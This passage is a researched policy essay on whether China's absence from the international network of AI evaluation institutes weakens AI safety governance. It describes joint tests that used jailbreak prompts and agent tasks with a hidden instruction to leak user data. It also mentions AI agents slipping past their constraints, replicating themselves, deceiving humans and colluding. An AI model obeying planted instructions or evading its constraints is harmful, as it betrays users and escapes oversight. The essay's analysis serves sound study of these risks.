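# Does China's absence from the international network of AI safety institutes weaken AI safety governance?

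## The network, its work, and how China came to be outside it

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of ten government bodies that compare their methods for testing advanced AI. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, whose companies and laboratories build some of the world's strongest AI models, has never been a member.

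People who work on AI policy disagree about how much China's absence from the network matters. Some think it leaves a gap in AI safety governance, meaning the rules, institutions and working habits that keep the dangers of advanced AI in check. Others think the network gets more done without China, and still others think the channels worth having are outside the network. Judging between these views requires knowing what the network does and how China came to be outside it. The network does rather less than either of its names suggests, and nobody has yet given an authoritative public account of how China came to be excluded or stayed out.

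### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two in the autumn of 2023. Several institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names but still do the same kind of work. In *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, written as the network first met in November 2024, Elmgren and Guest stressed how much the institutes differ. Some do research, others mostly recommend guidelines, and some have far more money than others. The AI Office, which fills the role for the European Union, is a regulator and did almost no research at that time. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, originally the AI Safety Institute) is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models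 Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

The network's main work is evaluation, which means running structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. An evaluator might give a model forty hacking exercises and count how many it solves, or ask it for help with a fraud in several languages and count how often it refuses. The score depends heavily on elicitation, the prompting, tools and settings that testers use to get a model's best performance. If testers do this badly, they will underestimate what a dangerous model can do.

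Testing a model depends on access as much as skill. Pre-release testing, which evaluates a model before its public release, requires the developer's cooperation. The developer of an open-weight model has published its trained parameters, so anyone can run, test or alter it without the developer's cooperation, and nobody can recall it.

### From Bletchley to San Francisco

China attended the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its delegation was led by Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. Elmgren and Guest note that some US officials had reportedly opposed the invitation. China also signed the summit's Bletchley Declaration. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that the signatories resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier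 AI safety".

Chinese representatives also attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by developers. But China did not sign the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, which led to the network. The statement's signatories referred to a network "among key partners", and the phrase "internationally inclusive", used at Bletchley, no longer appeared. That change is thin evidence of a policy on its own, since diplomats redraft for all sorts of reasons.

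The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the network's founding meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named four areas of work in its mission statement, each qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Members planned to advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, build common practices for testing, develop shared approaches to interpreting test results, and bring in countries "in all regions of the world and at all levels of development". Nothing in the founding text would bar China or any other state.

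The network launched with a joint statement on risk assessment, the results of a first joint test, and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, according to the fact sheet *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute.

### Three joint tests

The joint tests are the most concrete thing the members have done together, and they show what kind of cooperation China is missing.

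In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They used three public benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers): school arithmetic problems, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, and a knowledge test in fourteen languages. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) says the first two were probably too easy for the model. The testers accepted this because they wanted to find out whether three competent institutes would get the same scores from the same model.

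The three teams got different scores. On the arithmetic problems, Singapore measured 89.9 per cent accuracy, the British team 94.8 and the American team 96.4. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to the limit on answer length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2. The reading test produced a wider gap, which no bug explained. The American team, which had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, scored 82.7, against 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the United Kingdom. The difference in elicitation alone moved the score by more than nine points, so comparing two published scores without knowing how the testers got them can mislead.

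Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which the network published in February 2025 as the Paris AI Action Summit opened. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The members translated about 6,000 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (persuading a model to ignore its safeguards). A second AI model graded the answers, and people fluent in each language checked its grades. They found errors that the automatic grading had missed, especially in Telugu and Farsi. In a separate strand, the testers gave Mistral Large more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 longer hacking tasks.

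The languages tested included Mandarin and Cantonese. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and Australia repeated the Mandarin ones. Even without China, the network has people who can read Chinese.

The third exercise, which the members presented in Vancouver in July 2025, moved from chat to agents, meaning AI systems that plan a task and use software tools to carry it out. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. In the strand that Singapore led, two models worked through tasks involving fraud or the leaking of sensitive information, in nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. The better model handled about 33 to 57 per cent of tasks safely, depending on the language, and the weaker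 one about 14 to 35 per cent. In the earlier exercise with chat questions, the best rates had reached about 99 per cent.

The drop may be alarming, but the two exercises used different models and tasks, each model was tested on only 156 tasks per language, and the testers ran each combination once. Seah and colleagues claim only a directional result. Their evidence on automatic grading is stronger. The two AI judges disagreed with human annotators on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The judges were mostly too lenient, although both were stricter than the humans in Mandarin.

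The United Kingdom led the other strand, on hacking, and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). They tested two open models on two standard sets of hacking challenges, varying one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could produce, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), hardly raised its success rate. Faults in the test environment turned up in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may be too low. UK AISI's shorter account, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that Model F lost accuracy when the testers allowed more randomness in its output, while Seah and colleagues' full report says it was Model E. This discrepancy suggests that comparable measurement is hard even within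 one exercise.

The network's members did not test a Chinese model in the first two joint exercises. In the third, the organisers identified the models only by letter, so outsiders cannot be sure whether any were Chinese. Of the languages in the test, Model B's developer specifically supports English, French and Hindi, but not Mandarin, and the developer of Model D, one of the judges, supports only English. A Chinese origin would be odd for either. There is no similar evidence about Models A, C, E or F, or the additional models that France and South Korea tried. No joint exercise has produced a published result for a named Chinese model. China's absence did not prevent the testers from producing one, since anyone can download and run an open-weight model from China.

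The United States is missing from the list of participants in the third exercise. American officials did attend the directors' meeting that month, according to Australia's Department of Industry, and the hacking strand used software from the American institute. Still, the member with the most powerful AI industry sat out the network's largest joint test to date without consequence, which shows how loosely the network binds its members.

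### A new name and a first guidance document

In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the change as a pivot away from "safety". In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego alongside the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became Network Coordinator, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the network's change as a refocusing on the science of evaluation.

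In February 2026, members published eight points of agreement from the San Diego talks. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should fit the elicitation to the purpose, check transcripts for faults, and describe each evaluation separately. Headline findings should make sense to people outside the field. Results need estimates of uncertainty and some connection to real use, and testers should consider different languages and cultures. These are sound laboratory practices, and a competent evaluator in Beijing would be unlikely to object to any of them.

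Members had not agreed on five questions. Four were whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured trait could lead to harm, what to test first when money is short, how rigid report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI product rather than the model inside it. The fifth was what information evaluators should share and what they should keep to themselves. Ten mostly allied governments had not settled that among themselves, so they were very unlikely to have had a ready answer for China.

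In July 2026 the network met in Seoul, beside another machine-learning conference, and completed its first best practice document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as guidance for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. The document covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, the conditions for comparing evaluations, how to improve elicitation step by step, and how to log and debug test runs. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a US government document. Canada's institute published an essay alongside it, arguing for as much openness as possible about methods, except for material such as test data on chemical, biological or cyber weapons and details of successful jailbreaks. The network's next guidance will focus on agents.

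In July 2026 the network had the same ten members as at its founding. By mid-October there was no public sign of a later meeting or an eleventh member. Germany is the closest to a candidate, having decided on 8 June 2026 to create its own institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). The German government wants the institute to work with international partners towards common standards but has left much of its mandate open (Wählisch, 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*). France already has a seat alongside the EU's, so there is a precedent for giving Germany one.

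### What membership does not bring

The network has no binding rules, no inspections and no power over developers. In the mission statement, members describe what they "plan" and "intend" to do, but they make no commitments that could be verified through inspection, monitoring or data. Chinese membership would therefore not oblige any Chinese company to do anything, just as American membership does not oblige American companies.

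Membership does not give one member's institute access to another member's models. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from outside testers until US authorities had judged them secure. This left UK AISI without early access, even though the United Kingdom was the network's coordinator at the time. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied Washington directly, and on 12 October he announced that the institute would again be able to test models before release. Rozen's Reuters article, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, had reported the reversal a day earlier, citing the Telegraph. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be clear-eyed about permanence.

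Members also exchange sensitive information outside the network. On 13 October 2026 the United Kingdom and Canada renewed a partnership that covers information on frontier risks and possible coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The longer text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* says that sensitive reporting will go through the channels of Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership that the two countries share with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This suggests that the network is less of a channel for secrets than it might seem, which limits what China loses by staying outside it.

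### Absence or exclusion?

The list of members shows that China is absent from the network, but claiming that somebody excluded it requires evidence of a decision to do so.

Elmgren and Guest state that China was not invited to the San Francisco meeting, though DigiChina reports that individual Chinese experts took part in some of the sessions. Two months before the meeting, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, had said that officials were still working out which scientists might come.

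Neither the lack of an AI safety institute nor the failure to sign the Seoul Statement fully explains China's absence, since Kenya had no institute and had not signed, yet was invited. China had not designated a national institute as of November 2024, and in DigiChina's view this was at least part of the reason it was left out. But Australia also had no institute and was invited. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul Statement, but they attended only as part of the EU delegation.

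The remaining explanation is politics, in Washington, Beijing or both. Elmgren and Guest describe hesitation on the Chinese side. Beijing and Shanghai had each founded a local safety institute, and both were seeking national status. Copying an institution that Britain and America had invented would fit poorly with China's ambition to lead. The worst outcome would be to found an institute in order to join a Western-led network and then be refused entry. But there was also support for joining. In July 2024 Andrew Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, publicly urged the country to set up an institute and take part in the growing network.

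DigiChina considered much the same possibilities (slow bureaucracy, organisers who wanted "like-minded" partners, fear of a public snub) and concluded that the "back story remains unclear". That still seems right, and no published document shows whether China or the organisers hesitated first. The explanations are also compatible. If Chinese officials expected a refusal, they had a reason not to build an institute, and the lack of one then served as a reason not to invite them.

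### China's counterpart body

Three months after San Francisco the missing institute appeared, after a fashion. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) introduced itself at the Paris summit of February 2025, where the official list of side events called it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". It is a consortium of eight existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University, which acts as the hub
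- Peking University
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked think tank
- the China Center for Information Industry Development

CnAISDA's Chinese name includes the word "network", and its word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. The local institutes in Beijing and Shanghai are not members, although Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing one, is among CnAISDA's leading figures. The others include Yao; Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises China's State Council; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who has been CnAISDA's main public voice.

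Canada and France built their safety institutes as coalitions similar to CnAISDA, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a late 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful planning agency, has publicly confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA, but its exact relationship to the government remains unclear.

CnAISDA's weakness is its limited capacity. When AI Frontiers described it, CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own and no website in Chinese. It represented China in international discussions and was not set up to run evaluations or do research itself. Its founding document mentions early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic risks, but setting and monitoring them would take staff that it lacked.

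Some of its members do the technical work independently. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks and a set of evaluations of Chinese and foreign models. The testers used Inspect, UK AISI's free evaluation software, so British test methods had reached Shanghai without China joining the network. Other contacts have become harder. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which forbids American organisations to trade with it or transfer technology to it. Scientific conversation remains legal, but the limits are unclear enough to deter people.

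AI Frontiers' description is about a year old, and CnAISDA may have gained people and money since, but it had not joined the network by July 2026. It is not publicly known whether it ever asked to join or whether the members ever discussed admitting it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that US participation is aimed at practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A government with those aims is unlikely to welcome a Chinese application. The statement is poor evidence of the US position in 2024, when a different administration was choosing whom to invite, but good evidence of its position in 2026. Researchers have meanwhile proposed forms of partial membership, and China has put effort into the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization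 (WAICO), the Shanghai-based intergovernmental body that it founded with other states in July 2026.

### Four ways in which absence could weaken governance

The claim that China's absence weakens AI safety governance is too vague to test. Governance can be divided into four necessary jobs, and for each we can ask whether the network does it now and whether it would do it better with China as a member.

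The most urgent job is finding dangerous capabilities, ideally before a model is public. Individual institutes and companies do this work, with whatever access they can get, and the network contributes indirectly. The organisers of its joint tests chose models for convenience and variety, and the second exercise came with an explicit warning that the results did not show whether any model was safe to release.

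The network exists to make test results comparable. The pilot test showed that this was needed, and the 2026 documents address that need. If Chinese evaluators use different methods, a Chinese finding that a model is safe may be of little use to British evaluators, and vice versa. The loss from China's absence is smaller if Chinese evaluators adopt the same methods from published documents and free software, as the Shanghai laboratory has begun to do.

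Governments also need an incident channel, an agreed line by which one government warns another of a serious AI accident or attack. None of the four areas in the network's mission statement includes one. Outside the network, the Trump administration's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to Rozen. Days later, some 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to keep a registry of such incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). China's absence from the network does little to weaken incident warning at present, because the members themselves do not use the network for it.

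The last job is agreeing on practices that developers follow, and getting developers to follow them is the difficult part. The network writes for evaluators, and developers are free to ignore it. Developers' own promises have had discouraging results, both in China and elsewhere. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that closely follow the ones from Seoul, but DeepSeek was missing from a slightly expanded version that appeared the next summer. AI Frontiers judged compliance with the Seoul commitments patchy around the world and found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled theirs.

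## The case that China's absence weakens AI safety governance

The people who think China's absence matters include Western researchers, Chinese officials and academics, and the heads of American laboratories that restrict the use of their models in China. Most argue for safety cooperation with China in general. Only a few have written about the network itself, so it isn't obvious how much of the general argument applies to it.

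Adan, Guest and Araujo, in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, came closest to a full argument about the network, just before its first meeting in November 2024. They wanted a broader membership because no country is immune to an autonomous cyberattack or a weapon built with a model's help. They also thought a larger network would make safety standards more consistent between countries, and that new members would bring money, staff and legitimacy. Among countries close to the frontier of AI development, they named China as the most notable absentee. They acknowledged drawbacks, including current members' reluctance to work with a rival, and suggested partial participation for China as a compromise.

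The most specific recent statement comes from Sam Daws, who advises the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and once worked for Kofi Annan at the United Nations. In August 2026 he told the state-run Global Times that there should be scope for China to take part in the network's meetings. This would be less than membership, and Daws did not name any problem caused by China's absence.

### Harm that crosses borders

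An unsafe model can hurt people far from its developer's country. The Center for AI Policy's *A Recommendation for the First Meeting of AI Safety Institutes* argues that without a global consensus, each country must deal with "the risks posed by the lowest common denominator". *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of a security breach in one region that spreads through an AI system used worldwide.

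By signing the Bletchley Declaration, the Chinese government agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected this and similar public statements, and found experts in both countries who worry about AI systems escaping human control. Their search was not systematic, but it shows that the worry isn't purely Western.

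Chinese models are also strong enough for the worry to apply to them. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) writes that models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot are nearly as powerful as those from Anthropic and OpenAI, and probably carry many of the same risks, such as helping terrorists mount cyberattacks or design biological weapons. Chinese developers publish many of their models openly, and AP reports that these appeal to users across the developing world, partly because they often cost less. A dangerous flaw in one of these models would therefore affect users in many countries.

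Geoffrey Hinton is probably the most influential advocate of cooperation who is independent of both governments. He left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. In Shanghai in July 2025, he urged governments, universities and companies to form an international community of AI safety research institutions, according to Pandaily's *AI 'Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025*. He conceded that countries may refuse to share what makes AI more intelligent, but thought they could share ways of making it benevolent because they all want that. Under his plan, each country would do its own research and share the results with everyone, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*.

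Hinton's argument is appealing because it requires very little trust between governments. But it assumes people can separate safety methods from methods that make a model more capable. Separating them is harder for the network than for the research he had in mind, because the network works on elicitation, and Adan and colleagues list better elicitation techniques among the things an institute might prefer to keep from rivals.

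Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants China's cooperation for a different purpose, which is to slow AI development. In a September 2026 essay, he wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). He considers that cooperation necessary even though, in the same essay, he wanted the United States to slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on chip sales. China's foreign ministry responded with a complaint about "fearmongering". Amodei's argument has no bearing on whether a Chinese evaluator should attend the network's meetings.

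The argument from cross-border harm concerns two of the four jobs, finding dangerous capabilities and agreeing on practices that developers follow. It applies to the network only if Chinese membership would change what evaluators know about Chinese models or what Chinese developers do. One objection is that it would change neither, because members gain no access to one another's models and no power over developers. American membership has not prevented safety problems at American companies. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du cite recent incidents in which OpenAI's autonomous systems slipped past their constraints.

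Adan and colleagues have a reply, though it depends on the network becoming more ambitious. They wanted members to work towards agreement on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. Such an agreement would make it easier to tell a serious framework from a superficial one, but would be worth much less if it left out the Chinese companies. However, the network's first guidance document, written in July 2026, was for evaluators. The argument that China's absence weakens governance is therefore stronger for the network they hoped for than for the existing one.

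### Tests that China may not accept

Suppose British evaluators find that a Chinese model gives real help with a biological weapon. Chinese officials who had no part in designing the test might dismiss the result, and British officials might likewise dismiss a reassuring result from Beijing. This argument fits the network better than the argument from cross-border harm, because the network's main purpose is to make test results comparable.

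Statements by the network's own members support this case. The US AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that safety practices "must be globally adopted to the greatest extent possible", as Wasil and Durgin record. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) wrote, "As AI diffuses globally, so too must our approach to evaluation." It is hard to see how an approach could be global without China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN panel's estimate that China has about 15 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, second to the United States with about 75 per cent.

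China is also developing its own tests. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had begun building a state-led benchmark to address concerns including data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

The argument holds only if Chinese evaluators are more willing to accept tests they helped design than tests they read about. The evidence for this is mixed at best. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that several of CnAISDA's member institutions already test models. Some of their tests look for output that the government considers harmful to China's image. Others resemble foreign tests, such as checks on whether a model could advise a user on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of this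 work is sometimes unclear, but these institutions developed similar tests, and the Shanghai laboratory began using British software, without China being a member of the network. Singer and colleagues present CnAISDA as a case of safety ideas spreading between political systems without a formal international institution.

The best reply comes from the network's own pilot test, where teams compared code and logs to find out why their arithmetic scores differed. A Chinese team working only from published guidance would have had the same gap, but not the other teams' code and logs to explain it. Taking part therefore has an advantage over reading the guidance, at least when scores disagree.

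Another objection is that China wants to test for different things. According to Chan, most new public-facing models in China must pass a series of tests before release, but policymakers worry chiefly about political and social risks, such as a chatbot making the "wrong" statements about Taiwan. Western institutes are not going to adopt those tests, however much they work with China. Supporters respond by looking for overlap. Chan sees shared fears about cyberattacks and runaway systems, and Wasil and Durgin quote a Chinese technical standard under which service providers should be cautious with models able to deceive humans or copy themselves. Joint testing could be limited to those risks.

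The argument from comparable tests, though, depends on which Chinese body joins. It hardly works for CnAISDA, which mainly represents China abroad and does not test models itself, so giving it a seat might bring in diplomats rather than testers. The argument does work for the kinds of institutions Adan and colleagues suggested, which include the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from IAPS, the think tank that also published Adan and colleagues' proposals, likewise matches Chinese bodies to the different things that British and American institutes do.

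### Nobody to call

If a Chinese company's AI agent starts breaking into foreign computer systems, someone abroad will want to reach a person who understands the agent. They could do this faster if their country's evaluators met regularly with Chinese evaluators and already knew whom to call.

Several writers want something like this. An opinion article in the Korea Times, *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), proposes collective incident monitoring with crisis protocols and warns that channels between Washington and Beijing "should not be improvised". Zhang and Du argue that the United States and China both have an interest in containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through third countries and shared software, even if the United States does not trust China or share its best models. Daws thinks an independent body could watch for dangers after a model's release, including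 collusion between AI agents and attempts by models to replicate themselves. Adan and colleagues suggest that institutes agree on what counts as an incident, and that a standing group within the network might monitor harms.

The argument about incident warnings depends on the network's members using their contacts to warn each other, and they do not currently use the network for that. None of these writers shows that giving China a seat at its meetings would make the Saturday warning call possible. Some of the most prominent people in the field want to start with a new international body instead. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both signed the 400 scientists' call for one, according to bdnews24's *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

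Many Chinese and Western researchers already know each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. China has been the Americans' most frequent foreign partner since 2017, although most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes a series of joint dialogues that Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and other senior scientists began in 2023. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that AI was again a major topic when President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026.

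A supporter can fairly answer that academic contacts are fragile and often involve people without official authority. In early 2026 a leading AI conference barred some Chinese scholars from submitting papers, citing a US sanctions list. The ban did not last, but The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) describes Chinese scientists who fear that international platforms could suddenly exclude them. A co-author at a university also usually has no authority to tell a foreign government about an accident. CnAISDA's well-connected leaders might get a message to the right office, but they would still depend on others to find out what had gone wrong with the model.

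Zhang and Du's point about third countries holds despite these objections. A channel between Washington and Beijing does not help Singapore or Kenya if the attack runs through their systems. That is a reason to want a channel that includes many governments, and the network could become one if its members chose to make it one.

### Legitimacy and a second set of standards

Chinese writers and officials mostly object to who makes the rules. Two weeks before the San Francisco meeting, Li and Li (2024) noted in *Can't leave China out of AI*, a China Daily article, that China was not among the countries that had agreed to form the network. They insisted that it "must not be excluded" from setting global norms, but they also attributed the absence to China's "intention to distance itself" from efforts centred on the West. If China stayed away by choice, its absence does not support their complaint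 about exclusion.

Xi Jinping made the broader case in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that AI development "should not be a solo performance by any single country" and attacking the "overstretching" of national security, a long-standing Chinese complaint. AP reported the speech in the context of American restrictions on technology, so it bears on the network only indirectly.

Chinese critics often call groupings that leave China out "small circles". In April 2026, sixteen Chinese scientific societies declared their opposition to "exclusive 'small circles'", technological hegemony and academic barriers, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*. About two weeks earlier, Chinese scientific bodies had announced a boycott of the conference that had barred their colleagues, which was probably the more immediate grievance. Still, the phrase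 fits the network of AI safety institutes reasonably well, since its ten members include the United States and many of its allies.

The argument about legitimacy does not depend on China's motives for making it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that credible governance needs broad representation, and that a few countries now hold most of the decision-making power. It cites an index of 40 countries, only six of which had signed all five of the main international declarations and initiatives on AI safety. This shows low participation but does not establish that countries were excluded, since governments may choose not to sign.

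Legitimacy matters most for agreeing on practices that developers follow. The legitimacy argument holds only if some government or company outside the network would adopt a practice China helped write but refuse the same practice from the ten current members. This is plausible for some governments, but the argument's proponents give no example.

The network's members do not treat its work as pure science. NIST (2026) announced that the American institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, and other governments have reason to consider this when they judge the network's guidance. This weakens the objection that China's absence matters little because the network writes laboratory guidance, such as methods for logging test runs, whose soundness does not depend on who wrote it.

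A harder objection is that an eleventh member would not make the network representative. In September 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China wanted the United Nations to play the main role in AI governance, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Adan and colleagues partly accept the objection. They suggest that the network supply technical expertise to the UN and similar bodies and benefit from their legitimacy in return. The network could do this with or without China.

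The fear of a second set of standards is more concrete, because one may already be forming. In July 2026, at a UN-backed summit in Geneva, CAICT launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating AI models, which is close to the network's own purpose. Tanner and colleagues, who report the launch, think China wants to build an alternative institutional structure. Twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement with China to establish WAICO. If the two groups' methods diverge, results will be harder to compare, and developers may face conflicting demands or choose the less demanding standards.

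Leaving China out did not necessarily cause the split. CAICT published a framework for AI security in 2018, as DigiChina notes, five years before the first safety institute existed, so China would very likely have built its own system anyway. The supporters get some help from Daws, who observes that Chinese and Western experts have agreed on useful technical standards despite their governments' rivalry. This shows that agreement is possible, but the experts reached it in established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, so it doesn't show that the network is the place to seek it.

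### Inviting China and measuring the harm

Supporters of this view often move between arguing that the organisers should have invited China in 2024 and arguing that China's absence does measurable harm, two claims that need different evidence.

There is a fairly good case for inviting China, based on promises and consistency. The Bletchley signatories resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network, the US institute wanted to lead an "inclusive" one, and the organisers invited Australia and Kenya although neither had an institute. A sceptic can reply that a promise of inclusive research is not a promise of a seat in every group. Li and Li, Xi and the scientific societies are likewise making claims about China's rightful place. They could be right even if the network's work would be exactly the same if China joined.

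None of the supporters documents a case in which China's absence caused harm. That would require identifying a danger that evaluators missed, a sound result that Chinese officials rejected, a warning that came too late or a practice that a developer ignored, and then showing that Chinese membership would have made the difference. Adan and colleagues could not have done so, because they wrote before the network's first meeting. And no joint exercise has produced a published result for a named Chinese model, so Chinese officials have had none to reject. The lack of a documented case is therefore weaker evidence against harm than it might seem.

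The argument about comparable tests would be the easiest to check. A Chinese laboratory and a member institute could run the same test on the same open-weight model, at first using only the network's published guidance. If their scores agreed, Chinese evaluators would lose little by staying outside the network. If the scores differed until the teams exchanged code and logs, as happened in the pilot, supporters of the argument would have their first measurement of the harm from China's absence.

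## The case that the network works better without China

Few, if any, governments or think tanks have argued in print that the network should admit only like-minded states. NIST's statement about American values and authoritarian influence comes closest among official bodies, but it states an aim and makes no argument about membership. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, give the fullest reasoning about the network's size in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). They wanted the network to stay open to new members and did not argue against admitting China. Adan and colleagues proposed a partial role for China. Yet these two papers set out most of the drawbacks of a larger membership, so anyone defending the network as it stands has to rely on writers who don't share that conclusion.

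### Results that could help an attacker

When an institute tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, other evaluators can learn little from its report unless it includes which prompts got past the model's safeguards and how far the model then got. The same details could help an attacker. Adan and colleagues point out that such tests often involve classified information, and they propose sharing the methods only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence and have secure systems for doing so. CSIS adds that the law may prevent some institutes from sharing sensitive information about models at all.

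China is the obvious state to worry about. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the US government has its own security interest in keeping advanced AI capabilities from China's military and intelligence services, which could acquire them through "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of putting civilian technology to military use. The article is about capabilities copied from American models, but the same reasoning applies to a method that gets a model to find flaws in software.

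Elicitation makes the problem worse, because techniques that help testers measure a model's capabilities also help users get better performance from it. Such techniques matter more when the race between the United States and China is close. In June 2026, David Sacks, the White House's former "AI czar", put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

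All this is a good reason to keep some results from Chinese institutions, but it also applies to several current members, since most of the ten have no intelligence partnership with the United States as close as Britain's.

### What companies might withhold

Pre-release testing depends on the developer's cooperation, which is voluntary even in the United States. An executive order that Trump signed in mid-2026 set up a framework under which companies can choose whether to share certain advanced models with the government before release.

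Adan and colleagues warn that companies might be less willing to make such agreements if they knew the results would be shared more widely. That would hinder the most urgent of the four jobs of governance, finding dangerous capabilities before a model is public. Anthropic and OpenAI already restrict access to their products in China, and both would probably be uneasy about details of an unreleased model reaching a group with a Chinese member.

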